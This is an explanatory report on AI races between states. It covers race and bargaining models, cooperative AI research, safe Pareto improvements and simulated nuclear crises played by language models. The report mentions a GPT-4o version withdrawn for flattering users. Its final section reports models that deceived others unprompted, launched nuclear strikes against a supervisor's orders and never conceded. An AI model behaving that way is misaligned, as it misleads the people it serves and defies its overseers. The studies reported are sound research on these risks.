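# Cooperative AI research, diplomacy and arms control as ways to reduce conflict between states in an AI race

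## What does an AI race between states cost, and how might the cost be lowered?

An AI race is a competition between states to be first to build or deploy much more capable AI. Most writing on the subject is about the United States and China. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond that. Not everyone agrees that both countries are racing. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Donald Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both statements but concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

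Some researchers want to make an AI race between states less dangerous by developing AI that helps rivals strike bargains and keep them. Others prefer the older tools of governments, such as talks, crisis hotlines and arms-control treaties. Comparing the two approaches requires knowing what losses a race causes and how they arise.

### Three costs

States in a race may cut corners on safety, spend resources on outdoing each other, and go to war.

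The evidence for corner-cutting comes mostly from companies. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection from the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes a chapter on it by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He reports that around 2023, AI companies sometimes held a finished model for many months before releasing it. By 2025 they were giving outside testers days or weeks. Testing may have become more efficient, but then companies should also have been fixing more known faults before release. Brundage instead points to lapses such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw because it flattered its users. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the time all allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did.

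Governments might behave the same way, though that is an inference. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a formal reason to expect it. If each government values its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, a government that slows down for safety falls behind whenever the rival keeps going, so both reduce safety effort toward the lowest level they can tolerate. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that governments care more about relative power than about avoiding a disaster that would hit them too. The worst such disaster is loss of human control over AI, which Rendall and colleagues treat as a danger in its own right because it could ruin the winner along with everyone else.

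Spending on rivalry is harder to estimate. Much of the money going into AI buys useful products, so only the part that nobody would have spent without a rival counts as a cost of the race. The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of the same collection, calls arms racing costly but gives no figure. He does give a reason to think much of the spending would be wasted. A state that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's AI, so reaching AGI first would not bring a sudden military advantage large enough to justify a ruinous effort to get there. He adds that if AI did weaken a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, that country would spend more to restore it, which would create new dangers.

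An AI race could lead to war in several ways. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before any human can step in, much as trading programs did in the stock-market crash of May 2010. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each expect to win. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines preventive war, which a state starts now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. The state might fear that its rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge such a war unlikely in absolute terms, but even a small chance of war between nuclear powers could outweigh the other two costs together.

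### How each side's best choice can leave both worse off

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as one decision. Two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives a benefit *A*, while the other receives a benefit *B* from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to *x*, below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, which represents accidents, misuse or conflict.

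Against a cautious rival, then, accelerating raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but also lowers its payoff by *c*, so the country is better off accelerating only if the increase is larger than *c*. Take *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3, so that the increase in expected benefit is 12. A country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| Choices | Payoff if *c* = 5 | Payoff if *c* = 20 |
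|---|---|---|
| Both keep to baseline | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates, rival does not | 77 | 62 |
| Rival accelerates, it does not | 53 | 38 |
| Both accelerate | 65 | 50 |

When *c* is 5, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 77 rather than 70 if the rival is cautious, and 65 rather than 53 if the rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 65, although mutual caution would have given them 70 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the study's title. When *c* is 20, neither country gains by abandoning mutual caution. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country whose rival accelerates bears the shared cost either way and still has a reason to compete for the prize. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Neither government is tempted to cheat, but each needs confidence that the other will choose caution.

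Time can change the result. Let the countries choose again in every round, with probability *p* that AGI does not arrive in that round, and let them earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual caution is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*,

where *C* is the interim return to each country under mutual caution and *F* is the return to a country that accelerates alone. With *c* = 5 the bracket equals 7. If AGI has an even chance of arriving each round, caution must earn over 7 more per round than breaking away does. If the chance is one in ten, a margin of 0.8 is enough. So a distant finishing line makes restraint easier, provided caution earns the better interim return at all, which Abraham and colleagues leave open. Countries can also punish: a government that accelerates may expect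 its rival to accelerate from then on. The threat works only if the rival can see what happened, which is why the study puts such weight on verification, meaning checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it.

This analysis depends heavily on the assumption that the full cost *c* is incurred as soon as one country accelerates, so a government can never make itself safer by holding back alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows the two countries to be unequal and lets each side's caution affect the risk. In its model, a pause can be a government's best choice even while its rival races, if that government thinks losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough. Racing is most tempting when the two countries are nearly level, and a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. In an intermediate case, the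 leader pauses but the laggard sees an opening and keeps racing.

Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing the development of frontier AI. They model two firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any moment while safety advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster grows as capability runs ahead of safety. They compare two strategies, racing and pacing. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between. If firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, restraint becomes harder, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. Another RAND model, in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial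 General Intelligence* (2026), also suggests that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

In these models, governments are more likely to hold back if they think the shared danger is large. A smaller prize for winning and quicker detection of cheating also help in the models that vary them. The common result about shared danger is weaker evidence than it appears, because the models assume that the danger exists. Root adds cumulative risks in an extension, and the other three include a common disaster from the start. None of the models establishes which case the United States and China are in now.

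### Why rivals fail to strike a bargain

The RAND model includes war in the cost *c*. The standard account of why war would happen at all is *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon sets out to explain why states sometimes fail to find one.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a war over it with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Both states prefer any peaceful division that gives A more than 50 and B more than 30, so A's share can lie anywhere between 50 and 70. This is called the bargaining range, and its width, 20, is the combined cost of the war. The argument requires that neither government likes gambling for its own sake and that the two can divide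 the prize or make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. Fearon thinks both conditions usually hold, and traces war between rational states to two failures.

The first is private information, which is what one side knows about its strength or resolve and the other does not. Suppose fighting might cost B only 2 instead of 10. B would then refuse anything under 38, so A could safely ask for no more than 62. If A does not know B's costs, asking for 62 keeps the peace, while asking for 70 gets A more if B's costs are 10 but leads to war if they are 2. A does better on average by asking for 70 if it thinks the chance that B's costs are 10 is above 60 percent. B cannot convince A by announcing that its costs are low, because it would say so even if they were high. States can also have military reasons for secrecy. In 1904 Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how the two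 armies compared, but Fearon argues that they could not have shown this to the Russians without revealing how they planned to win.

Even when neither state has secrets, a deal can fail because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. This is a commitment problem. Suppose the two states will divide the prize only after A's chance of winning a war has risen to 0.95. War will then be worth 85 to A, so B can expect at most 15 in peace, whereas fighting now is worth 30 to B. A would be willing to promise B 35 to prevent the attack, since A would keep 65 and war today is worth only 50 to it. But once A is stronger, it will have no reason to keep the promise. B knows this, so it attacks. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power also underlie several other breakdowns in bargaining. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes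 the same problem with AI. Before either country builds superintelligence, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of all power and resources to a 20 percent chance of everything, but whoever then built it would no longer have any incentive to share.

How well this fits an AI race depends on how much each side would lose by fighting, as well as on the size of the shift. If each side's loss from war in the example rose from 10 to 60, as it might with nuclear weapons, attacking today would be worth 40 − 60 = −20 to B, which is worse than giving up the whole prize. Fearon's doubts about AGI rest on a similar argument, that states will still be vulnerable to nuclear attack after it arrives. Rendall and colleagues are less reassured, because even unfounded fears of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. The two failures can also reinforce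 each other. On Fearon's reading, fear of Russia's growing army did not cause the war in 1914 by itself, but it made German leaders much more willing to risk one while they misjudged who would fight.

### Which tool for which failure

Cooperative AI is research on helping AI systems, and the people using them, reach outcomes that all sides prefer, without changing any side's aims. GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a summary of the paper in which Allan Dafoe and co-authors set out the field, names four capabilities to work on: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions. For conflict between states, the work can be sorted into three kinds of tool. Bargaining tools help negotiators, human or artificial, find terms inside the bargaining range and avoid a breakdown over how to split the gains. Commitment tools help a party make a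 credible commitment, a promise that the other side has good reason to expect it will keep. Mediation tools are AI systems that hear from each party in confidence and propose terms. GovAI warns that some of these abilities lie close to coercion. For example, a government could also use commitment tools to make its threats credible.

Statecraft means the tools governments traditionally use to deal with rivals, including threats. The most important ones here are talks, hotlines and arms control. In talks, officials explain their positions and look for terms. A hotline is a direct link between leaders or military commands, kept open for emergencies. Arms control agreements limit what each side builds, tests or deploys, and often include inspections to check compliance.

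| Tool | Failure it should repair | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining research | Negotiators miss terms that both sides would accept | Better methods for finding and dividing the gains |
| AI mediation | Private information | Each side confides in the mediator what it would hide from its rival |
| Commitment technology | Commitment problem | Breaking a promise becomes visible, expensive or impossible |
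| Talks | Private information; lack of confidence in the other side's restraint | Governments explain their aims and agree on a joint course |
| Hotlines | Private information during a crisis | Leaders can quickly explain an accident or a false alarm |
| Arms control | Commitment problem; the prisoner's dilemma of the race | Limits slow the shift in power, and inspections expose cheating |

The table lists intentions, some of which face immediate problems. In Fearon's model, an announcement changes nothing if a bluffing government would make it too, and a government that would lie to an ambassador may also lie to an AI mediator. Talks alone might be enough in the RAND model's coordination game, where both governments already want restraint and only need to be sure of each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each would accelerate even after a friendly meeting unless something changed the payoffs.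 Brundage doubts that existing hotlines are fast enough for a flash war. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, argue that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Their objection also applies to the many commitment tools that need verification as much as arms control does.

Where to put money or people also depends on leverage, meaning how much an extra unit of effort lowers the expected cost of conflict. That cost includes lost safety, wasted resources, and the damage of war multiplied by its probability. A tool can be well suited to the failure it addresses and still have little leverage, because that failure rarely causes wars or because no government will use the tool. If the main danger is fear of a rival's future strength, better bargaining methods will help little, but a way to ensure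 that states keep their promises could help a great deal. If the main danger is a misread incident at sea, a hotline may help more than either. The choice between cooperative AI and statecraft therefore depends on which would lower the expected cost more with the next million dollars, or the next year of a good researcher's or diplomat's time.

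## How could research on cooperation reach governments in a race?

Researchers test most ideas about cooperative AI in games between software agents, but governments make the decisions that drive an AI race. The results could influence a government by three routes. It might delegate decisions to AI agents that the research has made better at reaching and keeping deals. Its human negotiators might take advice from AI tools. Or it might agree with a rival to install technology such as a monitoring system that shows compliance without exposing secrets. Each route has the same four steps, though the difficulty of some steps varies by route.

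| Route | A method that works | Adoption by rivals | Trust | Use in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents decide | Agents reach deals and keep them, even when their interests clash | Both governments hand over real authority | Each side trusts its own agent and can rely on the other's word | Leaders leave the agents in charge when the stakes rise |
| AI tools advise | The tool finds terms that skilled diplomats miss | One side's use may help; a shared tool needs both | Negotiators believe the advice and do not fear leaks | Leaders have time to consult the tool and are willing to listen |
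| Devices in agreements | The device exposes or prevents cheating | Both governments must install it | Neither suspects a hidden back door | The device keeps working when one side wants to quit |

A laboratory result improves only the first step, getting a working method. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps has a 50 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have. The overall chance of success is then about 6 percent. Research that raised the chance of a working method to 75 percent would raise the overall chance only to about 9 percent.

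Delegating decisions to AI agents would require the most from governments. Armed forces already use AI to recommend actions in battle (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*), but commanders still make the decisions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) raises the possibility that AI agents will replace people in diplomacy. Experiments are still far from that. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) used a game in which AI agents bargain with each other while trying to reach a goal. An agent often has to help first and benefits only later, so its partner has an incentive to take the help and give nothing back. Agents could cooperate better by negotiating their own contracts than through ordinary trading. Some contracts were written in computer code and others in ordinary language that needed interpretation.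 But contracts of this kind depend on something to enforce their terms, and great powers have no court above them that could do so.

*Cooperate to Compete* (2026) opens with an imagined G20 summit where countries send AI agents alongside their diplomats. The experiments use a conquest game in which players can see only the territories they control or border. In some games one person faced three AI opponents, and people did about as well as the best models. This is fair evidence that AI can handle a mixture of cooperation and rivalry. It has little bearing on whether a president would hand over authority to an agent, because losing the game doesn't harm a real country.

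Trust is also a problem. An AI negotiator could claim principles it does not hold, and *Full-Stack Alignment* lists how to detect this among its open questions. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how an AI model should behave. But current training methods sometimes fail to produce the behavior the developer intended, so a rival could read the document and still not know what the model would do.

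AI advice is easier for governments to adopt because people still make the final decision. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* invites proposals for tools that improve negotiation and conflict resolution, and includes armed conflict among the problems important enough to fund. The foundation suggests comparing results with what people achieve without the tool, and strongly encourages applicants to involve the intended users. Both steps would help show whether a foreign ministry might use the tool. However, even a very good AI adviser can only propose terms and has no power to enforce them.

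Devices in agreements are meant to fill that gap. One side may want to prove its military strength so that both can settle on terms that reflect the likely result of a war, but the proof would also reveal a secret weapon. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes a solution in which the first side discloses everything on condition that the other commits not to exploit the secret. They then settle the dispute by a lottery in which the first side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war. For governments, the hard part would be enforcing the promise, because the other side can't unlearn the secret. A government might also hesitate to acquire such devices. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that if the United States could make credible commitments about its use of AI, adversaries might find it easier to coerce it into making particular ones.

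### When would the research make a difference?

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) sets out two conditions that must both hold for such work to matter. The paper is about conflict between AI systems, so its analysis applies most directly to governments that delegate to such systems.

One condition for the research to reduce conflict is that AI systems would sometimes get into costly conflict without it. This could happen either because they lack the ability to find or secure a settlement, or because one of them prefers fighting to every settlement on offer.

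The other condition concerns intent alignment, which means that an AI system is trying to do what its overseers want. Work on conflict adds something only if intent alignment is either insufficient or unnecessary for preventing conflict. It is insufficient if aligned systems could still blunder into conflicts that their overseers would reject. An aligned system might bargain badly or misjudge how much its overseers would give up for peace. It could ask them, but it might already have distorted their judgment, or a catastrophe might have left them unable to answer.

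Developers may be able to make a system less prone to conflict even when they fail to give it the goals they intended. For example, rewarding agents for doing better than their opponents may teach them to harm opponents for its own sake. A developer could remove that reward without knowing what other goals the agents had learned. Clifton and colleagues acknowledge that steering a misaligned system in any particular direction looks difficult, and they are more hopeful about broad changes to its preferences than about detailed rules for bargaining.

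Clifton and colleagues consider only unendorsed conflict, which AI systems cause and which none of the people they act for would approve on reflection. The flash war that Brundage describes would qualify if neither government would have approved the escalation. They exclude endorsed conflict, such as a war that an AI system fights on the orders of a president who wants it, because it stems from human motives, which technical work on AI systems does not aim to change.

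### Do leaders choose the race?

That exclusion leaves room for a serious objection. Leaders set the budgets and deadlines in a race between states, and an AI agent that serves a leader who wants to win will help that leader race. Alignment doesn't change this, since Hammond and colleagues observe that agents can each be aligned with the people they serve and still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge. On this view, leaders endorse most of the danger, and research on cooperation can do little to reduce it.

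Leaders may choose to race or fight because they cannot find or trust a deal that they would like better. The prisoner's dilemma and the preventive war in the previous section are both examples. Clifton gives another, in which two countries claim a holy site that they cannot divide. Both might prefer drawing lots to fighting, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result. A device that could bind the loser to the result would prevent a war that both governments would otherwise have entered knowingly.

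So leaders who chose a conflict might still have given it up for a reliable agreement. This reply assumes that both sides would prefer some agreement to conflict, but leaders' motives can rule such an agreement out. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, A's share could lie anywhere between 50 and 70. Suppose A's leader expects war to bring political support worth 15. Then A will accept only a share above 65, and if the support is worth more than 20, no peaceful division satisfies both sides. Clifton makes a similar point about spite, which makes a conflict seem less bad to whoever enjoys the other side's losses. Cooperative AI research takes each side's aims as given, so it cannot help when those aims leave no division that both would accept.

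The objection is strong against delegation, because better agents will not stop a leader who orders them to compete. It is weaker against devices that make promises credible, because these could give a leader reason to cooperate. AI advice helps if leaders have misread each other. American leaders may have misread China, which Rendall and colleagues think does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but ordinary talks might correct that mistake as well as an AI adviser could. Treaties and hotlines also do little if both leaders prefer to compete, so the objection alone is not a reason to favor statecraft over cooperation research.

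### Will capable AI cooperate without help?

Very capable AI systems might work out how to cooperate on their own. Clifton describes methods they could use that human negotiators cannot. Two systems could let each other inspect copies of themselves until each understood the other's commitments. They could also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If such methods arrive in time, research today will add little. AI assistants might also do the research much faster later, so Clifton and colleagues accept that people should postpone questions that can wait.

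The main reply is that AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect a rival's reasoning or design a trustworthy successor. Even if they can do both, it may take time, and a side that stops to make its systems more transparent may fall dangerously far behind. A race between states would create pressure not to stop.

Haste could also produce commitments that nobody can undo. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that each order a successor to demand 60 percent of a disputed resource. If each gives the order before it can see what the other has done, both are bound to demands that cannot both be met. Being better at making binding promises would not prevent this, and might make it more likely. For the same reason, Clifton doubts that improving AI systems' ability to commit would always reduce the losses from conflict.

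This shows that early mistakes could last, but not how likely such mistakes are. DiGiovanni expects AI systems to adopt safe Pareto improvements, a promising bargaining method, by default, and argues only that the stakes justify making this more likely. DiGiovanni also thinks that current models may make clear mistakes of this kind in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and that the results may not carry over to later models. For states, early mistakes may also not last, because a government can replace a poor negotiating model with a better one the next year, unless the first has already made an irreversible commitment or started a war. The argument for early work is therefore strongest where governments might soon let AI systems make binding decisions, and much weaker where the systems only advise.

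### What the field works on

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes from advanced AI, once dealt with governments more directly. Its 2020 agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, covered governance as well as technical work and drew on international relations. The group's overview, *Research*, still describes that agenda as influential, but the *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes a narrower focus. The group runs experiments on how language models acquire malicious personalities, and its theoretical work aims to get AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements.

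The intended audience has narrowed too. In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk chose to build relationships with AI safety researchers, leading AI companies and AI safety institutes, some of which are government bodies. DiGiovanni plans a pitch to technical staff at AI companies. Few people do the bargaining work. According to the center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), very limited capacity was holding it back, and only one of eight summer fellows was working on it, while six worked on model personalities.

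DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes diplomacy between national AGI projects among its examples of bargaining. The model assumes that commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information. DiGiovanni does not expect these simplifications to matter much for the most promising ways of preventing conflict between AI systems, but they matter a great deal for governments, because they assume away the two problems that Fearon uses to explain war.

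The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, has a similar emphasis. The twelve projects on its list of grants from December 2024 cover subjects such as how agents recognize each other's intentions and how language models negotiate, and none is about relations between states. In *Research Grants 2025* (2025), the foundation gave highest priority to understanding and evaluating how AI systems cooperate, and described its focus as "AI for cooperation", not "cooperation for AI". A project on a treaty to limit AI development would seem to fall outside that focus unless AI helped to negotiate or enforce the treaty.

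A later grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation funds Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to measure AI systems' ability to coerce. Some of the abilities that help AI systems coerce also make commitments credible, so the project could help governments judge which tools are safe to share with a rival.

The foundation's newest program is mainly about large populations of AI agents with different owners. In June 2026 the foundation announced a fund of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA. The fund's priorities are realistic test environments, the behavior of agent networks, protocols for identity and commitment, and oversight. None is about states, although protocols that withstand attacks by hostile agents might be useful in an agreement between governments. The foundation's summer school in August 2026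 included talks on collusion between AI agents, on law, and on using AI to find common ground between groups, but none on relations between states.

A small part of these researchers' work starts from the problem that states themselves face. *Demonstrating Restraint* asks how a country with powerful AI could reassure rivals who might otherwise attack it. It leaves open whether promises of restraint would reduce the risk of war with fewer downsides than preserving a balance of AI capabilities, and suggests that strategic questions about restraint may suit scholars of international relations.

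## Can bargaining research keep a crisis between states from escalating?

Two sides can understand each other perfectly, prefer a settlement to a fight, and still fail to settle. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, both states prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to going to war. But A wants 69 and B wants to give only 51, and if both hold out, they may fight anyway. Bargaining research looks for ways to prevent such clashes or make them less destructive. Its main proposal has firm mathematical support, but the evidence on how AI agents behave in a crisis comes from games.

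### Why capable bargainers clash

Sometimes each side sincerely thinks a different split is fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this normative disagreement and illustrate it with a small game. Two players must pick the same option or get nothing. Option B gives 4 to one player and 1 to the other, and option S gives 2 to each. A player who wants the largest total picks B, and a player who cares most about whoever does worst picks S. Another common rule, maximizing the product of the two expected payoffs, favors tossing a coin between the options. All three rules are impartial, but if two companies train their negotiating agents on different ones, the agents may end up with nothing.

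When two players' positions are symmetrical, every impartial rule leads to a fair coin toss, but rival states' positions seldom are. Stastny and colleagues found that agents trained with methods that produce cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma failed to cooperate in asymmetrical bargaining games. Agents that could switch between fairness rules cooperated significantly more. But a rival can exploit an agent that accepts several rules by insisting on whichever one suits the rival best. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between reliable cooperation and protection from exploitation as fundamental.

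A clash can also come from a hard demand that one side makes purely for advantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. The two AI systems in the previous section both commit in this way when each locks in a demand for 60 percent of a resource. Closer monitoring has mixed effects, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's version of the 2020 agenda on cooperation and conflict. It will probably help a state notice its rival preparing an irrevocable threat, but it also gives the rival more reason to make one, because the threat is more likely to be seen.

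### Making a clash harmless

One response is to change what happens when bargaining fails, without changing the bargaining itself. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in the instructions to negotiating agents that leaves no side worse off, however the agents bargain. The two sides can adopt one without agreeing on what is fair.

Suppose two states, A and B, each send an agent to negotiate over a prize worth 100. Each agent makes either a hard demand for the whole prize or a soft demand for half, and chooses the hard demand half the time. If both make hard demands, they clash and each state loses 50. This happens with probability 0.25 if the agents choose independently. Now suppose both states instruct their agents to replace any clash with a harmless substitute worth 0 to each side, such as neither state getting the prize and neither fighting.

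| Demands | Probability | Payoffs to A and B before | Payoffs to A and B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both soft | 0.25 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| A hard, B soft | 0.25 | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
| A soft, B hard | 0.25 | 0, 100 | 0, 100 |
| Both hard | 0.25 | −50, −50 | 0, 0 |
| Average | | 25, 25 | 37.5, 37.5 |

Each state gains 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 in expectation, and no other outcome changes. The states didn't need to predict how often their agents would clash. If the true probability were 0.1, each would gain 5, and if it were zero, neither would lose anything.

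This works only if the states also tell their agents to treat the substitute as if it were as bad as the fight, a loss of 50 for each side. With the original payoffs, a hard demand and a soft demand each earn 25 on average against a rival that presses hard half the time, so neither agent has a reason to change how often it presses hard. If the agents instead treat a clash as harmless, a hard demand never does worse than a soft one and does better whenever the rival is soft. If both agents then press hard every time, each state gets 0, less than the original average of 25.

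*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with a story about two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to send the army to claim the desert or to yield it and defend only existing territory. If both armies go, each country's payoff is −3. The parliaments can instead forbid the commissions to raise an army and let them claim the desert by sending only a leader. If both leaders turn up, there is no war and each country's payoff is 1. The parliaments have the commissions treat this outcome as −3 anyway, perhaps by paying them accordingly. The new game has the same structure as the old one, so Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the commissions should play it the same way.

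The story depends on three assumptions. The parliaments must delegate the decision to the commissions and not take it back. Each commission's instructions must be visible to the other side, and must apply only if the other side has given matching ones. Otherwise one country could keep an army while its rival disarmed, and in this example it would gain 5 and the rival would lose 5. Finally, the commissions must bargain as they would have without the change.

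Real leaders would find the last of these especially hard to meet. A parliament can pay commissioners as if a harmless meeting were a war, but a president who knows there will be no war won't fear one. States might also send tougher negotiators once failure does less harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects a rival to take part only if this doesn't lead the other side to demand more. One test it considers is whether an agent demands the same as it would have if its rival had refused to join.

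Later work tries to make the method less demanding. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study computer programs that act as agents and can respond to each other's code. When the programs' original choices would lead to a wasteful outcome, they switch to one that is better for both. Each side must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments, and nobody can verify this for a foreign cabinet. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) instead examines commitments that the other side can verify afterwards.

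Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, found a method that doesn't require agents to pretend that a harmless outcome is costly. In their version of chicken, a crash gives each player −9, while every other outcome gives the two players a combined 6. The players first sell an outside investor a claim to 24 if both choose "dare". They then write down their moves instead of making them. If both write "dare", they carry out a safe outcome worth a combined 6 and pay the investor 24, which leaves each with −9, as after a crash. Each player also keeps half the price of the claim whatever happens. That price is about 0.67 if the investor expects each player to dare one time in six. Because the price doesn't depend on the moves they then choose, the players have the same incentives as before, but they make a payment instead of crashing.

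The method assumes that players can transfer value without loss and have no budget limits, but two nuclear powers could hardly pay an outsider enough to make a failed negotiation as bad for them as a war. In tests on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size, letting players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements much more common and more valuable, but it also tended to make choosing between them harder. The players may then have to bargain over which improvement to adopt.

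Single combat, in which two champions fight in place of two armies, did something similar without AI or formal theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions it as a historical precedent but warns that there are important differences. Single combat worked only if the losing army accepted the result, and a state today would likewise have to accept the substitute. The method therefore does little about the commitment problem behind preventive war.

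### Language models in simulated crises

Safe Pareto improvements take the agents' bargaining as given. To study how AI agents would actually behave in a crisis, researchers have had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an early experiment in which every model escalated at first, though peaceful actions were more common than escalation and violent or nuclear actions were rare. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some deceived others without being told to and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not prevent this.

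Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer simulations in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

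| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of the deadline. But a model that seems restrained in one test may behave differently in another.

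The most worrying result for bargaining research may be that no model made a concession in any game, although eight of the available actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. Threats did not work well, as opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after a nuclear threat or strike. Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that the agents are "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold."

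Some of the escalation came from the rules of the game. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, which always made the action one to three steps more severe. A critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents and notes that they caused two of the three all-out wars. Both were GPT-5.2's, so the 14 percent in the table does not reflect a deliberate choice. The critique also notes that aggression was correlated with winning in this game. These objections weaken the findings about all-out war, but they don't explain why losing models never tried a concession.

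Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the models' training data is partly responsible. Writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie acknowledge that nobody can say with confidence how much each of these influences affects the models.

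A larger test in August 2026 had less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight American and Chinese models short scenarios written by experts, rather than Payne's game, and asked them to choose one course of action from a list. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in all. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. The models chose nuclear threats more often, 8 to 22 percent of the time depending on the model.

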